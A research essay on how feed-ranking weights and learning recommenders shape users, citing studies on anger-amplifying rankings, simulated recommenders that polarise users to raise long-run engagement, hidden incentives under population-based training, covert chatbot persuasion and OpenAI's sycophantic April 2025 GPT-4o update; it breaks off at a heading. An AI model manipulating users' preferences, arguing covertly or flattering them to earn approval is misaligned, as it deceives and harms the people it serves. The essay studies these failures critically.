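People on X write about 400 million posts a day, and each user reads a few hundred at most. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, a typical platform removes clearly illegal material, picks a set of candidate posts for each user and then ranks the candidates. For the ranking, prediction models estimate how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it, share it and so on. The post's score is a weighted sum of these chances:

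$$\text{score} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_Kp_K$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$, and $w_k$ is the number of points the company gives that reaction. In an invented example with only two kinds of reaction, a like is always worth 1 point, and the company is deciding what an emoji reaction should be worth:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Score if an emoji is worth 1 | Score if an emoji is worth 5 |
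|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Angry political post | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The political post ranks above the photo once an emoji counts for more than about 3.6 likes. The user's tastes and the predictions stay the same, so which post she sees first depends only on the weight.

A full ranking formula often has hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper reports on a workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms.

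This kind of formula scores each post separately and doesn't plan ahead, unlike the simulated recommenders that learn to change their users' tastes. Engineers consider longer-term effects when they adjust the weights. They usually test a new version for a week or two, and measure a team's progress over six to twelve months by comparison with users who didn't get the new features. Many of these tests measure clicks, views and how many people come back, so weights that keep people angry and coming back could pass even if no one intended that effect.

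Ranking by engagement succeeds by the companies' own measures. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20 per cent less time on Facebook and 10 per cent less on Instagram over the next three months.

### What Twitter's ranking selected

People may spend more time on a feed without preferring what it shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each person, they collected the top ten tweets from the personalised timeline and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed (the chronological timeline). Participants saw the tweets in random order. For each one, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The chronological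 timeline is a useful baseline because someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking.

These are the differences between the personalised and the chronological timeline, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the ratings spread:

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
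| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The personalised timeline also had more partisan tweets and more hostility towards readers' political opponents (0.24 SD each). Its political tweets left readers feeling worse about the other side (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, because they assumed companies' tests would favour pleasant feeds that people return to. Readers did feel slightly happier (0.12 SD), but their anger rose more than twice as much.

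The researchers then built a third timeline from the same twenty or so tweets, choosing the ten that each person had most wanted to see. It contained less anger and more happiness than Twitter's personalised timeline, and was less partisan and hostile. But most of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two timelines. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem.

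This third timeline was a small simulation. About half of its tweets were available only because Twitter's algorithm had already picked them. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might find civil ones from the other side that people would like to read. The study also measured reactions to single tweets, so it can't show whether the anger lasted.

A later study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), suggests why what people engage with differs from what they prefer. The researchers compared the personal values of 715 American users, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well (0.30),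 but the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to go against them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values. Their replies matched much less closely, and Democrats' replies went slightly against their values, probably because people often reply to argue. X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the reactions that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but at that weight they would supply about two thirds of the total score if every other reaction counted as one like. A user who argues with posts she dislikes could therefore receive more of them and reply again. Epstein and colleagues did not test this mechanism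 directly, and their data on individual reactions came from only 149 people.

Neither study shows that X's algorithm promotes posts in order to make people angry. A calm post with the same predicted reactions would get the same score, so anger raises a post's score only through the replies and other reactions it helps produce. It may not even produce them, since an angry post about a major event might draw replies because of the event, with the anger only a by-product. Ward and colleagues propose a test of intent that would guarantee the replies and check whether the algorithm still promoted the angry post. Outside researchers can see which posts the algorithm promotes, but they can't run this test because they can't change what the algorithm is rewarded for.

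### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Leaked documents reveal more about how Facebook chose its weights. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) between friends and family. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found a second motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

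The company measured meaningful interaction in points:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Significant comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. According to an internal note described by the Texas television station KVIA, Facebook based the points partly on experiments in which some people's posts received a few more likes or comments than usual. Analysts used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after each kind of feedback. So the 30 points for a comment reflected how much comments encouraged the post's author to post again, not how the conversation made its readers feel. Any comment of about five words or more counted as significant, so an insult of that length earned as many points as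 a message of condolence.

Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained about the effects in an email to Facebook that autumn. The BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If all the comments were long enough to count as significant, they counted as much as 480,000 likes before any multipliers. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform", while their posts about animals and self-care had trouble reaching people. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so he had a commercial reason to complain, but Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar view. They concluded that the heavy weight on reshares gave angry voices more reach, and that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared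 posts.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 per cent negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own tone. Still, the accounts describe an effect that experiments on individual readers can't detect, because it changes the posts available to everyone.

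The change achieved some of the company's aims. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. There is less evidence that the change improved well-being. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal survey of 100,000 people that found no difference in general well-being between users of the new feed and a group who had kept the old one for six months. In another internal test, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5 per cent. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users told Facebook that their feeds had got worse, but the comparison with people on the old feed is better evidence of the change's effect.

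In 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Facebook had already done this for posts about civic issues and health, where early tests showed it reduced false content. In a memo, Anna Stepanov, who led the team, reported Zuckerberg's response to extending the change: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memos suggest that managers tolerated some anger and falsehood for the sake of engagement, rather than setting out to produce them. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the platform existed. This is a fair objection to blaming the ranking for all of those divisions, but it doesn't settle whether the ranking made them worse.

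#### The angry emoji

Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that Facebook gave extra weight to all emoji reactions, including "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". According to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary, Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji took more effort than a like and showed that the post had made a greater emotional impression. By that reasoning, the extra weight directly rewarded emotion, whether pleasant or unpleasant.

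Reason (2021) objected that critics had left out the "love" emoji, which had the same weight as "angry" and which people used about 26 times as often (11 billion clicks a week against 429 million). This is a good argument against the idea that the formula mainly rewarded anger. But a ranking compares individual posts. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a digest of the leaked documents, internal research found that the posts with the most angry reactions were more likely to contain misinformation, toxic political content or anti-vaccine claims. A high weight for "angry" helped those posts in particular, even if most emoji points across the platform went to posts about weddings and babies.

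Facebook reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction in steps, eventually to zero, which limited the spread of content that drew it. "Love" and "sad" ended up worth two likes each, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. Angry comments could still raise a post's score.

### Experiments that changed people's feelings

The strongest evidence that a feed can change feelings comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately altered the ranking. In the most notorious, reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion through Social Networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), researchers left some posts out of the Facebook feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012. In one group, each post with a positive word had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out whenever the person loaded the feed. In another group,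 the same happened to posts with negative words. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

The researchers then counted emotional words in what people wrote:

| Posts removed | Change in positive words | Change in negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.10 percentage points | +0.04 percentage points |
| Negative | +0.06 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |

The largest effect was one fewer positive word per thousand a person wrote, or about 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues call this emotional contagion, but they measured what people wrote, not how they felt, and people may adjust their tone to fit the conversation without feeling any different.

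The experiment also changed how much people wrote, a less famous result that matters more for the design of feeds. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words than the control group, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer. These results would give a company that trains its feed to get people to write a reason to show emotional posts, especially positive ones.

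The publication caused an outcry. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives two main objections. Participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms, and no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Cornell University, where two of the authors had worked, had decided that its review board had no jurisdiction because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended the decision to publish. He noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on research, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out.

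A defender could add that Facebook tested rankings all the time and any of those tests might have affected people's moods without anyone measuring it. But this supports closer oversight of ordinary tests just as strongly as it defends the experiment. In later academic experiments, researchers asked for consent first.

#### Less hostility in the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, ran an experiment with 1,256 volunteers on X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence, and classed a post as hostile if it had at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving hostile posts down the feed for some people and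 adding more of them for others.

People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts among those who saw more. The effects on emotion had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. Three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience, so a platform could presumably shift users' anger in this way without their knowing.

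Showing people more or fewer hostile posts had no significant effect on how often they visited, liked or shared. Rates of liking and sharing were somewhat higher with more hostile posts and somewhat lower with fewer, so a larger study might find a small effect. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones, so a feed that ranks by engagement may promote hostility mostly because it promotes political posts.

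The longest experiment of this kind, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), ran from September 2024 to February 2025. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or careful reasoning, and a second also demoted insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones that both Democrats and Republicans would probably find valuable. The fifth added news from 95 reliable and politically varied sources.

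Together, the five rankings reduced dislike between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare the effect to reversing about two and a half years of rising polarisation, which makes a very small change sound large. The ranking that also demoted outrage (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD) each had a significant effect on its own. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

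Changing the ranking reduced the time people spent per day by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. If X's own ranking had already maximized time on the site, changing it should have reduced that time. Some of the anger that X's ranking promotes may therefore bring the company no benefit.

#### What individual experiments miss

Other large experiments found no effect on polarisation. In 2020, researchers working with Meta switched people to chronological feeds, removed reshared posts or showed less from like-minded sources, and political attitudes barely changed. Stray and colleagues also cite a 2026 *Nature* study in which Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The study found mixed effects on political opinions but none on dislike between the parties.

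These results are consistent with those of Milli and colleagues, who measured how people felt straight after reading each tweet. A feed can make people angry many times a day without changing how they feel about the other party three months later. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources on Facebook by 70 per cent, because replacing the normal ranking removed the terms that demoted such sources as well as those that rewarded engagement.

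Each of these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of a platform's users, so politicians and publishers had no reason to write differently. If the Polish and Spanish parties described their behaviour accurately, a ranking's main long-run effect could come from changing what people post, which an experiment on readers would miss. For the same reason, Stray and colleagues expect that their own rankings would do more good if a whole platform adopted them, which is plausible but untested.

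### Asking users instead of counting clicks

Companies can also ask people what they think of a post. Facebook has asked whether a post is "worth your time", and YouTube asks viewers to rate videos. Only a few users see these questions, so the company trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer and adds the prediction to the ranking formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already did this.

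The holiday photo and the angry political post can show how it works. Suppose the model predicts a 60 per cent chance that the user would call the photo worth her time, and a 30 per cent chance for the political post. With an emoji worth five likes and a weight of $v$ on the survey, the scores are

$$\text{photo: } 0.35 + 0.6v \qquad \text{political post: } 0.45 + 0.3v$$

The photo comes first again as soon as $v$ is above one third.

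Ranking by stated satisfaction gives platforms better content and sometimes more loyal users. In a 15-day test on political posts in 2020, ranking partly by whether people were predicted to call a post "worth your time" cut views of misinformation on Facebook by 12 per cent. Several companies told a workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with people continuing to use the platform, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

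The public evidence is better for quality scores, which rate a post without asking the user. YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Total watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was rising. For one group of users, Facebook removed some quality terms, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. A two-week test would have favoured the wrong version in both cases.

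#### How a survey answer can mislead

Survey answers are harder for outsiders to manipulate than likes or complaints. People sometimes report or block accounts to push down posts they don't want others to see. A survey goes to a random sample, so a campaign can't easily flood it with answers.

The company has more room to influence the result, because it writes the question. People answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people angry?" Asking whether a post is worth someone's time does little to separate good posts from excellent ones, because almost any post can pass. Workshop participants described trying out wordings until the answers matched a quality measure the company already had. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could use this method to find an innocent-sounding question that justifies a controversial decision.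 Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a good use of a survey, but it means the answers were not an independent check on the company's judgement.

Posts can also rank highly because of errors in the predictions. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in answers. A formula that weights the prediction heavily would favour posts that resemble popular ones in whatever features the model uses, and people who make a living from posts would learn to copy those features.

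Even if a feed predicted readers' answers perfectly, a post could still change those answers by changing how readers feel. People answer after reading, when a post that flatters their side has already affected them. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking by honest answers alone was enough to remove many of the other side's tweets while leaving attacks on that side in place.

A company could try to avoid these problems by asking about well-being or satisfaction with the whole platform, but ranking changes barely affect the answers. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the effect on such broad measures is usually under 0.05 standard deviations (SD) after one to six months. By a standard calculation, an experiment needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01 SD. Counting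 comments is much easier for engineers who have to decide on a change within two weeks, which helps explain why companies still rely mainly on engagement. An average can also hide harm to a few people. For example, diet videos may seriously harm someone with an eating disorder but have no effect on most viewers.

Satisfaction can also conflict with other goals. Stray and colleagues asked participants four questions about their recent experiences on each platform, and the answers got slightly worse under the new rankings (by 0.038 SD). The ranking that added news had the largest effect on dislike between the parties but also the largest drop in reported experience (0.068 SD), so a company that chose its ranking by those four questions would not have added the news.

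## Simulated recommenders that learn to change their users

A recommender that plans many steps ahead can raise its reward by finding better items for its users, or by changing its users so they are easier to please. Carroll and colleagues (2022) give two reasons why changing users can work. A feed may hold far more content for one taste than for another, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

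Suppose a user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones. Each right-wing article annoys her and multiplies her chance of clicking on later left-wing articles by 1.1, up to a ceiling of 75 per cent (the multiplier is invented). A recommender that maximizes only the next click always shows her left-wing articles and averages 12 clicks over 30 articles. Showing one right-wing article first loses 0.3 expected clicks but adds 0.04 for each left-wing article after it, so the recommender makes up the loss after eight more articles. A recommender that maximizes total clicks over all 30 articles does best by showing seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones, for about 18 clicks.

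### Polarising users first

The click rates in this example come from one of five simulated users in a study by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. The five ranged from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and the partisan users became more interested in their own side's articles after seeing the other side's. The recommender could observe only how many articles of each kind it had shown and how many the user had clicked, not the user's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. They chose a simple version that provably converges on the best policy, so that poor training could not hide an incentive to manipulate.

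With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the 30 articles testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing content. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on these, and in the second half it showed them mostly left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it had no way to polarise in this model. The same pattern appeared with partisan users who were not included in its training.

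Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering, meaning that a recommender manipulates a user's opinions as part of a policy to maximise long-term engagement. They define it by comparing the trained policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two policies differ in any situation, the recommender exploits user tampering. Researchers can make this comparison in a simulation, but a company can't make it with real users because it can't stop recommendations from affecting their preferences.

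Kasirzadeh and Evans also wrote a simple policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the source that had the best click rate. It earned a similar reward. They find this worrying because training kept converging on tampering even though a safer policy was almost as good. The result also suggests that a company might lose little by avoiding deliberate tampering, although the random phase would have polarised some users by chance.

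### Incentives that the training procedure reveals

Training a recommender only on the next click doesn't always stop it from learning to change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how this precaution can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A recommender's inputs are its users, so it can cause this shift by changing individual users' interests or by making some kinds of user leave. The shift can be good, as when a collision warning makes a driver brake and prevents the predicted crash.

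Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a program behaves as if the incentive did not exist. For example, a recommender trained on the next click could score better in the long run by changing its users, but its training gives it no way to learn this.

To find out what might reveal a hidden incentive, researchers had a program play a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Cooperating lowers the current round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. Always defecting earns −0.5 per round, and always cooperating earns 0. A program trained only on the current round's score should defect, and with ordinary training it did.

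The researchers then used population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At intervals it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although each still learned only from its current reward. Copies that happened to cooperate scored higher in these comparisons, so the procedure kept more of them. A version of Q-learning that ignored future rewards also cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three runs out of five, without any selection among copies.

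Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect on a simulated news site, where a small neural network learned to predict clicks. Showing a topic raised users' interest in it, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further and sped up changes in the mix of users. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly.

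The researchers tried to fix this with context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment at every step. Another program then benefits from any change the first one makes. The method largely restored defection in the prisoner's dilemma but did not work well on the news site.

Companies do something similar to population-based training when they test several versions of a feed for two weeks and keep the one with the best results. Even if each version ranks posts only by the user's next reaction, the test also rewards any version that makes its users easier to please within the two weeks.

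### Penalising shifts in preference

If shortening the horizon can't be relied on, a designer can try to measure how a recommender changes people and penalise it. The method that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2022 has five steps:

1. Collect records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model that estimates each person's current preferences from their history and uses them to predict their next choice.
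3. Before releasing a new recommender, run it on this model. Add each simulated choice to the person's history and repeat, to see where their preferences go.
4. Choose some "safe shifts", which are ways for preferences to develop that the designer is willing to trust.
5. Measure how far the new recommender departs from them, and retrain it with a penalty on the departure.

The model represents a person's preferences and an item as lists of numbers, $u$ and $x$, whose product $x^{\top}u$ is the item's value to that person. The departure from a safe shift is

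$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^{\top}u_t - x_t^{\top}u_t^{\text{safe}}\big]$$

If a user now values a video at 0.9 and would have valued it at 0.2 under the safe shift, that video adds 0.7 to $D$.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopted whatever tastes their feed made convenient. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave a recommender a reason to move everyone towards those tastes. These are the average totals over 1,000 simulated histories:

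| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but from items its users would originally have found worthless. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree. The improvement in the last two columns is unsurprising, since the researchers trained the penalised recommender on those same measures.

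A real designer would have to train and test the recommender on the model from step 2, because nobody can observe users' true preferences. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised recommender still ranked first, and the model's estimate of its total score across the three measures was nearly right (15.15, against a true score of 15.52). But the model was much less accurate about the unpenalised recommender, which most needed checking. It overestimated that recommender's score as 7.17, when the true score was 3.36.

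The designer also has to choose the baseline. Ideally, Carroll and colleagues would use the preferences a person would develop if they could see and absorb all the available content. Nobody can collect such data, so they use a random feed instead. But a random feed influences users too. In their simulation, it shifted users' preferences in the opposite direction from the long-run recommender. On a real site, it would mostly show the kinds of content people upload most.

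Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that the other baseline, a user's starting tastes, goes out of date when, for example, she becomes interested in politics on her own. Under either baseline, a feed could lose reward for introducing someone to opera, even if they were grateful. The designer also sets the size of the penalty, so a company could adopt the method but make the penalty too small to matter.

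### Long-term recommenders in use

Several platforms now train recommenders on longer-term results. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a Spotify system that recommends podcasts based on expected engagement over the next 60 days. Waiting 60 days to measure engagement with each new show would be too slow, so the system predicts the 60-day result from the first days of listening and updates the prediction daily. In a live test it beat a version that did not use this early information, and Spotify now uses the method for hundreds of millions of listeners. Although the system doesn't plan a sequence of recommendations for each listener, it could still favour a show that changes people's tastes, because any extra listening within the 60 days counts towards the show's reward.

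Other systems do plan sequences. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a live test of a video recommender that used reinforcement learning to maximise reward over a whole session. The recommender increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 per cent, compared with one that looked one step ahead. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports that a system for building lasting ties between viewers and creators on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou raised watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent.

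The papers present such gains as signs of satisfaction or long-term value, but a person who watches more may have found better videos or acquired a habit. Asking people directly helps distinguish the two. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports a week-long test on 5.1 per cent of a short-video platform's traffic, in which training on questionnaire answers improved both stated satisfaction and watch time. But a week is too short to reveal a slow change in taste.

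A field experiment shows how hard it is to tell a change in the user from a change in the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a temporary campaign for a social cause on a platform. The recommender learned from what people did during the campaign, and their engagement stayed higher after it ended. The researchers attribute this mainly to the recommender learning what people already liked, not to the campaign persuading them.

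### Whether real people change as simulated users do

The main objection to the simulations is that the researchers designed the users, so the shifts may come from that design. Krueger and colleagues say that their news site produces shifts by construction, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. The simulations show that a learning system can find and exploit a weakness in simulated users, but not that real people have that weakness.

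Newer simulations use language models as users. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), each simulated user starts with a profile that a language model writes from a real person's history, and the profile changes as recommendations arrive. This method stays closer to real data, but the language model still determines how the simulated user changes. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) found that a setting meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also altered what the user liked, which distorted measures of satisfaction.

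Experiments on real people have mostly found small effects. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people on a site that resembled YouTube. In three of them, people chose up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, the site offered some people three videos from the same side and one from the other, and the rest two from each. The slanted recommendations raised the share of liberal videos watched by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 among conservatives. But political attitudes barely moved, with significant effects in only one of the three experiments, of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results also give little support to the assumption behind the user-tampering simulation, since people who saw more of the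 other side did not become noticeably more partisan.

The sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, so the results can't rule out a slow effect over months. They also can't rule out a strong effect on a few vulnerable people. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts to estimate what people would have watched without recommendations. It found that since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, people's viewing had mostly reflected their own preferences, and the recommendations had, if anything, a moderating influence.

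The best evidence on slow, covert influence comes from a chatbot experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) had 3,160 people use a custom-built assistant for four weeks and then divided them into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary assistant, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

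| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, and weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up.

One reason is that the assistant had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. Low exposure is only part of the explanation, because Velez and colleagues estimate that people who did receive the argument shifted by 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is much weaker than a sustained argument. When the researchers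 paid people to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to favour it, opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and more than half of the shift remained three weeks later.

People in the covert-argument group were also slightly more likely to say the assistant was trying to persuade them, and slightly less inclined to keep using it. A system rewarded for keeping its users would therefore lose reward by arguing covertly. The user-tampering simulation leaves out this loss because its users never leave.

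The assistant differed from the simulated recommenders in ways that probably made it less effective. It followed a fixed instruction, so it could not learn which people were easiest to persuade or which tactics worked on them. It had to wait for a suitable subject to come up, while a recommender chooses everything it shows. It also had to argue against people's existing views, while a recommender can be rewarded for any change that increases engagement, including moving people further in the direction they already lean. A direct test would give some people a recommender trained for long-run engagement and others one trained on the next click, and track their clicks, tastes and opinions for months.

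## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and training on human approval

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

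OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

### A new signal in the reward

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

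An invented example shows how this can happen. A user shares a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a gushing one. The main signal scores the frank answer at 0.8 and the gushing one at 0.7. Users give a thumbs-up to 60 per cent of frank answers and 75 per cent of gushing ones. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the rewards are

$$\text{frank: } 0.8 - 0.2w \qquad \text{gushing: } 0.7 + 0.05w$$

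The frank answer earns more as long as $w$ is below 0.4. Above that, training favours the gushing answer, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights or compare the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up signal, so they can't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. OpenAI says only that the ratings probably amplified the shift and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

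### Why the tests missed it

Before its release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality. The company's safety tests focused on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and none of its pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI chose the users' approval over the testers' impressions and released the update.

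The user trial was a weak check for flattery. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use, which partly overlapped with what the training had aimed to improve. A model that had learned to earn ratings through flattery would therefore also do well in the trial.

OpenAI later promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with personality, deception and reliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers and let volunteers try some versions early. It planned to change the reward itself by revising its feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

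### When approval training increases agreement

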